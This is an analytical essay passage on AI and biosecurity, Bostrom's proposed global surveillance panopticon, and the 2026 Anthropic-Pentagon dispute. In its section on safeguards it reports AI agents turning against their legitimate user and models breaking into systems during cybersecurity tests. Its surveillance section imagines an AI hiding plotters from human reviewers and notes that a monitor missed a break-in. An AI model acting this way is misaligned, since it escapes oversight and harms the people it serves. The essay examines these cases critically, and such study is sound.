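For the first two rows, a public model is probably good enough. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this general OpenAI model answered 99% of safe biology questions, so its safeguards rarely block harmless work. (It refused only 66% of high-risk questions, while the best models refuse over 90%.) A lack of money and equipment is more likely to hold back early warning. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends upgrading wastewater and air monitoring nationwide and using an AI system to combine the data, which doesn't require a model that can design a virus.

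DNA screening is harder to classify. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. AI protein-design tools can weaken this check by producing a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a different sequence. An attacker might also split an order into small pieces. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs against both methods at once. The programs had recently been updated to handle AI-designed proteins, and two of them reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), which is better than the US government requests in its screening framework. Upgraded versions of the other two also performed better than before.

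That is good news, but Horvitz still sees an urgent need for other methods because AI design tools will keep improving. Fourth Eon is working on one that tries to predict what a sequence would do, rather than checking what it resembles. A program that did this well would also help an attacker tell whether a new toxin would work. Its owner could reduce the danger by keeping it on the owner's servers, limiting how many sequences each customer can check, and returning only a yes or no.

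The last row has no such easy fix. OpenAI bans the use of its models for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. But a scientist designing a vaccine to withstand future mutations has to ask which mutations would defeat it, and an attacker would ask the same thing. They differ in purpose, which a model can't determine from the question alone. This is the best argument for vetting users, and it also makes it essential that the vetting works.

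### Why biology may favor attackers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that attackers have an advantage in biology because a pathogen spreads on its own, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly note that AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but someone still has to manufacture each vaccine dose, ship it and give it to a person. They contrast this with cybersecurity, where attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI.

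Covid-19 shows that design accounts for little of the delay in getting a vaccine. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorize it until December. An AI that designed vaccines perfectly would have saved two days, though it might also have shortened the trials by suggesting better ways to run them.

Delay is dangerous because outbreaks grow exponentially. Suppose ten people have a new disease when doctors identify it, and cases double every week. After 100 days, CEPI's target for a vaccine, there would be about 200,000 cases. If the vaccine arrived four weeks earlier, there would be about 12,500. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay home or become immune, but a few weeks still matter a lot. Finding the disease four weeks sooner would help just as much as speeding up the vaccine by four weeks,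 and it requires far less dangerous knowledge.

Even with better AI models, clinics need staff to vaccinate people, and governments may not fund such slow parts of biodefense. Buntz reports that the White House's 2027 budget request would eliminate a program that prepares US hospitals for emergencies, while sparing work on drugs and vaccines.

However, the attacker's advantage mostly begins once the pathogen is released. Before that, attackers also need materials, equipment and skill, and a failed experiment can set them back months or infect them. Screening DNA orders helps at this stage. Air-cleaning systems help later, but they are already running when the pathogen arrives, so nobody has to set them up in a hurry. Amodei allows that better technology could eventually give defenders the advantage, and Vitalik Buterin expects that measures like these would do so.

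### A wall can trap a disease

Protecting one country can also make a biological attack on it more tempting. In an invented example, Countryland's border wall discouraged war with Nationplace, but it also removed Stateground's fear that a pathogen released in Countryland would spread back. The Stateground balance was 1:50, which brought the geometric mean of the two compound balances to about 1:4, in favor of attack.

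Whether the wall did harm depends on the earlier balance with Stateground, which the example doesn't give. The wall improved the balance with Nationplace sixfold, so under this way of averaging, it makes matters worse overall only if it worsened the balance with Stateground by more than sixfold. For that to happen, the balance with Stateground must have been better than about 1:8 before the wall. If it was already 1:10 in Stateground's favor, the wall improved the average.

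The average also gives equal weight to a border war and a pandemic. Giving the biological conflict nine times as much weight would change the result from 1:4 to about 1:30. Neither ratio measures how likely an attack is.

The least realistic part is the wall. It would have to stop every traveler, smuggler and infected animal for months to make Stateground confident, and few countries could survive being cut off so completely. Stateground would also have to worry about retaliation from Countryland and its allies, not only about infection.

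Vaccines pose a more plausible version of the same problem. A state that could secretly protect its own people against a pathogen would have less reason to fear releasing it, and AI that speeds up vaccine design makes such protection easier. Vaccinating a whole population against a disease nobody has seen would be hard to hide, though a government might settle for protecting its leaders and soldiers. Sharing vaccines widely removes most of the advantage, which supports OpenAI's preference for projects that publish their results. Clean air is safer still because it reduces both infections in the country under attack and the chance of the disease spreading abroad, so the attacker gains less from the attack.

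### Insiders, stolen accounts and false alarms

The worst biological attack in recent American history probably came from someone who worked in biodefense. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, though a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it. Ivins died before any trial. His laboratory would easily have passed OpenAI's checks on whether an organization has a legitimate mission.

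OpenAI requires customers to give the model only to people who need it and to have controls against insider threats. Much of the work of preventing misuse therefore falls to the customer, and a university lab whose students come and go will find it harder than a national laboratory. OpenAI's own monitoring can flag suspicious use, but a biodefense researcher's ordinary questions are difficult to tell from a malicious colleague's. If a reviewer notices misuse a week later, OpenAI can close the account, but the user will already have the answers.

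Someone who stole an employee's login would have the same access until someone noticed. Stealing the model itself would be harder but much more serious, because a thief with a copy could use it without monitoring and train away its remaining refusals. Judging by the June scores, the thief would gain little scientific knowledge beyond what GPT-5.5 Pro has. A future Rosalind trained on virology would be far more valuable to a thief, and OpenAI should count that against any plan to build one.

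Errors in outbreak warnings carry a different risk. An AI that checks wastewater from 1,000 sites every day and wrongly reports a dangerous new pathogen in one check out of 1,000 would raise 365 false alarms a year. If there were one real outbreak that year and the AI caught it, only one alarm in 366 would be real, and staff would soon stop reacting. A second, independent lab test that wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100 would reduce the false alarms to about four a year, which a health agency could investigate properly.

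A single false alarm can do harm if leaders act on it too firmly. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysis. An AI that wrongly identified an outbreak as a foreign attack could do much more harm, particularly between nuclear-armed states. OpenAI's June plan calls for expert review and says that AI should strengthen existing surveillance institutions rather than replace them. Governments should insist on expert review for warnings that point to a deliberate attack.

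Withholding Rosalind would also have drawbacks. Vaccine researchers would face more refusals when they asked about dangerous pathogens, at a time when an Ebola strain without a vaccine was killing people. Attackers would lose little, since general models with similar knowledge would remain available and some of them can be tricked. On present evidence, giving the model to a limited number of well-run laboratories seems reasonable. Leaving out real-time filters is harder to justify, at least for customers who work on outbreak forecasts or protective equipment and would hardly ever trigger them.

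### Could safeguards make a model misbehave?

Simeon Campos, who had pushed for stronger safeguards against misuse, now thinks they may be causing misalignment. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026), he argues that training a model to resist every attempt to extract forbidden help makes it "paranoid" about anything close to the subject. He says no human could withstand such persistent and skillful manipulation without becoming deeply suspicious, and that a model in that state may turn against its legitimate user.

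The November incident involved a swarm of AI agents and Campos's cofounder, known as Davidad. Campos describes it by adapting the line HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, uses to refuse an astronaut's order. He blames the agents' safeguards, but he had no comparison with agents that lacked them, so he offers an explanation of one event, not yet evidence of a general pattern.

Campos proposes experiments that could supply the evidence. One would give a model a series of tasks that come gradually closer to hacking, to see whether it becomes more hostile to its user. Another would compare models with different combinations of trained refusals and outside filters. He suspects filters may also cause trouble, because a filter that ends an agent's run is in effect a threat to that agent.

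The break-ins during cybersecurity tests fit his theory only partly. They clustered around hacking, as he notes, but Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had switched the filters off, so filters can't have caused the break-ins during those runs. The models also attacked too readily, which we would hardly expect from models with a trained aversion to hacking. Anthropic found that more practice at accepting failure reduced biased reasoning, which points to the way it rewarded persistence as a cause.

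Campos's practical advice for biology is narrower than his theory suggests. He would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, but in biology he would drop only the refusals that developers train into the model and keep the filters that catch dangerous requests. SecureBio's tests give this some support, since the filters stopped requests that the early GPT-6.2 Astra would have answered. The tests also show the risk of dropping trained refusals, because if a filter failed, the model would no longer refuse the requests that got through.

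Rosalind could help test the idea. It comes from the same base as GPT-5.5 but has looser refusals in biology and no real-time blocking. If Campos is right, Rosalind should be more cooperative and honest than GPT-5.5 when a legitimate user asks it to work on dangerous pathogens, and about the same on everything else. OpenAI's system card doesn't include this comparison, but the company has both models and could run it.

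## Bostrom's proposal for monitoring everyone

Vetting users and screening DNA orders can stop an attacker only if the attack requires something a supplier controls. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how civilization could survive if people could cause mass destruction without any such supplies. One possibility he explored was recording everyone on Earth all the time and using AI to spot anyone preparing an attack. Such a system might stop catastrophes that no other defense could, but it would also give a tyrant an almost perfect means of control.

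### An urn with a black ball in it

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck. People can't put a ball back once they've drawn it, because they can't uninvent a technology.

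In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In this scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could ask other physicists not to publish the idea, but he would have to tell them why, and others would find it anyway. A government could ban nuclear physics, but physicists would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after losing a few cities, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids on homes and executions on the spot. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is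 able to build another bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

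The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

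He describes four ways for a civilization to be vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident | A physics experiment destroys the planet |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Nuclear rivals who can each survive only by striking first |
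| 2b | Huge numbers of people gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |

In the first type, a more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

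### From the hypothesis to surveillance

The argument for drastic measures has five steps:

1. Technology will keep developing, because ending all invention is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself.
2. Some future technology may be a black ball.
3. If it is easy to use, someone in the apocalyptic residual will use it, even if punishment is certain.
4. Milder measures, such as secrecy or control of materials, work against some black balls but not all.
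5. General protection therefore requires police who can stop almost anyone before they act, and global institutions that can restrain states.

One milder measure would be to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from the first type by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a black ball would need one willing attacker or thousands to devastate civilization. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten across a range of three to six powers, halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of a power, or 5% to 10% of the range, which matches his estimate.

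The last step combines surveillance with global governance, which address different problems. Surveillance addresses the first type, where the danger comes from individuals. It does little about states with reasons to strike first, and Bostrom admits that greater control over citizens could make wars between states worse. Preventing such strikes calls for global governance. Some cases call for both. For example, if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, any country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

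The argument depends mostly on its second step. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to an early version of the paper, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stressed the dangers of relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). The fourth step also matters, because it requires protection against every possible black ball. Someone who expects the danger to come mainly from engineered pathogens could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer monitoring laboratories to monitoring everyone.

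### The high-tech panopticon

A panopticon is a prison designed so that guards can watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He made the name Orwellian on purpose. The tag has microphones and cameras pointing in several directions, and continuously uploads encrypted sound and video. AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing.

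If something looks suspicious, the AI sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse.

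Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. He gives this as a price at which the system would be affordable, not as an estimate of its actual cost. For 8 billion people, it comes to $1.12 trillion a year, which is close to 1% of output today. The tag, data transmission, storage, AI and staff would all have to be paid for with 38 cents per person per day. Bostrom thinks the system could even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes, and with them much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. That assumes the system works as intended. The $140 figure also leaves out the harm to people it wrongly accuses and the cost of forcing billions of people to wear the tag.

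### What Bostrom endorses

In his paper, Bostrom treats the hypothesis as a reason for surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the chance that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against. Futurism described his view less conditionally, reporting that he thinks mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to prevent humanity's destruction. Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He also warns that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government.

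Bostrom's firm recommendations are much milder than monitoring everyone. He wants to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, improve the tracking of laboratory equipment, and expand background checks for people who do certain kinds of biological research.

Still, Bostrom sees a case for building the panopticon in advance and keeping it on standby, because it would take years to build and a black ball might give only hours or days of warning. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system, but says the protection might be worth that risk. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He also allows that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the scheme on everyone else. Any rival that saw a superpower preparing to do so would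 have strong reason to arm itself.

Critics have therefore taken the surveillance proposal seriously. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* rejects it partly because it could lead to permanent totalitarian rule, though its author admits to low confidence. Maxwell Tabarrok made a related argument in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, and a commenter replied that Bostrom had acknowledged these dangers and had never claimed that surveillance would solve every problem. That reply is fair to what Bostrom wrote, but his paper has pages about the benefits and, as he says himself, "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, so it isn't enough to decide whether to build the system.

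### Looking for 1,000 plotters among 8 billion people

Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and an AI detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. That would be very good for a system that has to infer people's intentions.

| | Plotters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | About 8 billion |
| Flagged | 990 | About 8 million |
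| Not flagged | 10 | About 7.99 billion |

Only about one in every 8,000 people the detector flags is a plotter. As with the outbreak warnings, false alarms far outnumber true ones because almost everyone it checks is innocent.

Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This detector flags 8,000 innocent people for every plotter. Reducing that to a hundred would require an error rate 80 times lower, or about one innocent person wrongly flagged in every 80,000.

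That is also the result of screening everyone only once, whereas the panopticon would monitor people continuously. If it judged each person afresh every day with the same error rate, it would raise 2.9 billion false alarms a year, an average of about one per person every three years.

Human officers could handle this number. If each check took ten minutes, an officer could do 48 in an eight-hour shift, and about 167,000 officers on duty each day could do them all. The United States has several times that many police. But each officer would see a real plotter only about once in 168 shifts. The officers would get used to dismissing alarms, much as the hospital staff approve their security agent's requests after a glance. If they feared missing someone, they might instead detain people on weak evidence.

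The ten plotters the detector misses are just as serious a problem. They could destroy ten cities with easily made nuclear bombs, which would fall short of Bostrom's definition of devastation, but one plotter with a sufficiently deadly pathogen would be enough to meet it. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 1,000 plotters is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about one in 23,000. For a 99% chance of catching them all, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 100,000.

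### What better AI would change

Better AI could greatly reduce the false alarms. It could recognize that the person mixing chemicals is a teacher preparing a lesson, or check a suspicious purchase against the buyer's job. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, there would be 8,000 false alarms for 990 real ones, and police could investigate each case properly. An alarm is also much less harmful if it leads to a polite question rather than an arrest.

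Showing that the AI almost never misses a plotter would be much harder. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 realistic trials without a miss. Very few people have attempted mass destruction, and there are no cases involving technologies that don't exist yet, so the trials would have to use actors or simulations. Real plotters might behave differently. Watching people every day gives the AI more chances to catch someone who slips up, but not someone who has learned what it looks for. Plotters could also use AI to practice avoiding detection.

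Better interpretation can't always reveal a person's purpose either, since vaccine research and weapons work can involve the same steps. The tags also record people, so they would be little help against an AI agent that ordered materials or broke into a laboratory's computers by itself. Bostrom points out that the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because the tags would show them whatever people typed or saw on their screens, but this works only if a person is at the screen.

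### The operators and the AI that chooses what they see

A ruler who controlled the panopticon could find opponents before they organized. With little change to its software, the AI that looks for people building weapons could look for workers planning a strike. Governments already use AI to analyze surveillance data, which is part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but none can yet watch every conversation in every home.

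Bostrom's proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision, with the rest removed or made anonymous. This could stop a corrupt officer from spying on a neighbor, but it would do less against a government that appointed the heads of all the bodies. Requiring their agreement also conflicts with the reason for keeping the system on standby. If a black ball gives only hours of warning, the bodies would have little time to examine the evidence, and a ruler could invent an emergency to rush them. Bostrom also notes that even a well-run system might inspire other countries to build one without its safeguards.

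The AI could be misaligned or hijacked. It decides which recordings the officers see, so it could protect plotters by failing to flag them, or bring down an honest official by flagging innocent behavior. An officer can correct a false alarm after watching the recording, but nobody would watch a recording the AI had passed as harmless. One of Anthropic's AI monitors would probably have passed the Mythos 5 break-in as harmless too. If the same AI interpreted the recordings and watched the officers, one fault could disable both the surveillance and the check on it.

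People could check random recordings that the AI had not flagged. If reviewers checked recordings of a million people a day and the AI was hiding all 1,000 plotters, they would find one every eight days on average, provided they recognized the plotting. If it was hiding only ten, finding one would take about 800 days on average. Using several unrelated AI systems would help more, though models from different companies have shown some of the same faults.

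### Watching laboratories and chips instead

Monitoring a narrower group produces far fewer false alarms for each plotter caught, because plotters are more common in that group. Suppose 100,000 people order synthetic DNA and ten of them are plotters. The same detector would catch nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 100 others. One in 11 flagged people would be a plotter, compared with one in 8,000 under universal monitoring, and a supplier could check all 110 by asking about their work.

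Bostrom proposes something similar for biology. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. He would also have suppliers check who their customers are. Staff at US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already undergo vetting, but he argues that a plotter can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the US rules focus on samples of organisms when information and technology are becoming the greater danger. As the tests of DNA-screening software showed, AI can also help disguise a dangerous order, so the screening has to keep improving.

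*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, partly by monitoring the specialized chips it depends on. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of these chips, so inspectors could watch data centers instead of private homes. Even so, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium under this plan, and as high if the United States races to build advanced AI and takes control of it worldwide.

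Some proposals would keep broad monitoring but hide most of what it collects. Nielsen (2023) sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" in his notes on the hypothesis. Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, mentions a panopticon that would use encryption to spread control among many parties. Its AIs would answer questions about security threats without revealing the private information behind the answers, and anyone could verify how they worked. That could prevent much casual abuse, but it wouldn't reduce the false alarms, because hiding a person's name doesn't make the AI better at judging what that person intends.

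Bostrom also suggests making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, but someone has to decide who they are. If the detector were used to identify them, it would have to monitor everyone first, and about 8 million innocent people would have to wear tags.

Narrow monitoring fails when an attack needs only things that are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example. No known technology makes such an attack possible. The attacks that worry biosecurity experts still require skill, equipment and materials, so it makes sense to monitor those first. A discovery that removed the need for all three would be harder to deal with, and it might come too suddenly for anyone to build a panopticon in response.

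### Could surveillance create the attackers it looks for?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything. If surveillance slid toward totalitarianism, it would produce more of these people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

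A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković doesn't measure how often repression has this effect. But with so many false alarms, even a rare effect could matter. If one in 10,000 of the 8 million people wrongly flagged became a plotter out of anger, that would add 800 plotters, nearly as many as the system had caught. A panopticon would probably catch most of these too, but each new plotter would increase the chance that it misses at least one.

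Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. Researchers could do this by mapping which technologies lead to which others. A map that worked would be very useful, but it would also be a list of ways to destroy civilization, and its keepers would have to guard it like a list of unpatched software flaws. Ćirković presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's, and he accepts that something like the panopticon could prove necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

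### Is concentrated power acceptable when attack is cheap?

Some people accept the concentration of power and argue that the alternative is worse. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* assumes that superintelligent AI will make some weapons cheap and nearly impossible to defend against. For example, an attacker could release two pandemics at once for far less than it would cost to prepare for both. The essay argues that if even one such weapon can end civilization, a central authority stronger than everyone else has to stop others from getting it. In its scenario, the United States and China control the technology together. It suggests that most people might still live well, because AI would create so much wealth that a few generous rulers could support everyone at little cost to themselves.

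A long reply to the essay objects that people also enjoy power over others, often more than they enjoy being generous. It argues that rulers began to take ordinary people seriously when guns allowed a peasant to kill a knight, and that people who can't threaten their rulers will end up like the citizens of North Korea. History only partly supports this. China had gunpowder by the ninth century, and peasant armies overthrew dynasties there, but it remained a monarchy until 1912. And a weapon that could kill billions would threaten everyone, not just the rulers.

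Herd goes further than the essay and argues that secure power tends to improve people. Past rulers faced rivals, flattering advisers and the risk of a violent death. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would face none of these and could safely be kind. Herd puts the chance of a good outcome at 90% to 99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. One commenter was not much reassured by the argument, since it implies that past rulers hurt people whenever they benefited from it. In a written debate with Herd, the blogger cousin_it doubts that an all-powerful ruler would ever think to ask the AI for help in becoming a better person.

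Even if Herd's figures are right, the risk is hard to accept. A democracy can vote out a bad leader, and dictators eventually die, but a ruler with a loyal superintelligence and a camera on every citizen might stay in power forever. Herd's argument also assumes that the AI is loyal, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee.

*Resilience via fragmented power* takes the opposite view, that civilization is safer if no small group can dominate or destroy it. Vitalik Buterin's program for decentralized defense also rests partly on distrust of concentrated power. Herd's best reply is that spreading power may not get rid of the panopticon. If everyone had an AI that could design new weapons, someone would have to watch what everyone did with it. That conclusion doesn't follow if defenses stay ahead of the weapons, or if building the weapons still takes materials and equipment that are easier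 to watch than people.

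## The dispute over AI surveillance between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US military demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work. The surveillance would use records that the government already holds or can buy, so it would not need cameras around people's necks, as in Bostrom's panopticon. Once such a system exists, only the supplier, the law or the government's own restraint can limit what officials do with it.

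### The contract and its two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

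In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in every AI contract it signed. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance for different reasons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values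 even where it is legal. Better AI could therefore remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would make the objection to surveillance more pressing.

### What a language model adds to government data

Amodei's main example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Most of these records reveal little by themselves, but AI can combine them into a picture of someone's whole life, and do it for millions of people.

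Suppose an agency buys location data from phone apps, with code numbers in place of the owners' names. One phone is usually at a house at night and at an office during the day. Property records link the house to two people, and a staff directory shows that one of them works at the office. The agency now knows who owns the phone and can see that this person went to a clinic, a mosque and a protest.

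Ordinary software could already match records like these if they were neatly formatted. A language model can also read the ones that aren't, such as emails, court filings, social media posts and transcripts of calls. It can infer that a nickname in one document and initials in another probably refer to the same man. It can then summarize his file or, if an official asks, list the federal employees who attended the protest and have criticized the president online.

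AI greatly reduces the labor that surveillance requires. If an analyst needed four hours to read and summarize one person's records, covering 340 million Americans would take 680,000 analysts a full year. If a model could instead read 75,000 words about each person for ten cents per person, reading everyone's file would cost $34 million. These figures are invented, but even a cost ten times higher would be small for the Pentagon.

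The model would also make mistakes. If it put someone else's records in 1% of files, 3.4 million people would have a false entry they didn't know about and couldn't correct. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude this way or planned to. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department objected to letting a supplier decide how it could use Claude.

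### What US law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of location records from a phone company. The ruling did not address data that anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

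Other rules apply specifically to the military. The Posse Comitatus Act limits its role in enforcing civilian law, with exceptions, but it is far from clear that the act would stop military analysts from studying purchased data. Many of the limits on what military intelligence may collect about Americans come from executive orders and department policies, which a president or defense secretary can rewrite. Limits on autonomous weapons can be rewritten in the same way. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets.

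So a promise to stay within the law still allows a lot of surveillance, and the executive branch can allow more without asking Congress. This is the best argument for Anthropic's position, at least on surveillance.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, replying that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger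 and the other treated it as essential.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have prevented a company that sewed army uniforms from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

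The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Negotiations were still under way on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

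OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, relying partly on existing law and partly on safeguards that OpenAI would run. In a leaked post to employees, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologized for the post's tone. After public criticism, OpenAI announced added wording that prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. If the Pentagon could accept this wording from OpenAI, its dispute with Anthropic was about more than the limit on surveillance. However, the word "deliberate" leaves room for an agency to gather data on Americans while looking for someone else.

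The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early use of other companies' frontier models, tuned for the military.

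### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, each with its own procedure for court challenges, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The cases had opposite outcomes, within a month of each other.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | August 27 | September 25, by two votes to one |
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
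| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalties | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Strikes down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upholds the other designation, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

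In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin examined the four-page memo that Michael had written to justify the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not alter a deployed model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon typed into it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which made it hard to believe that they feared sabotage.

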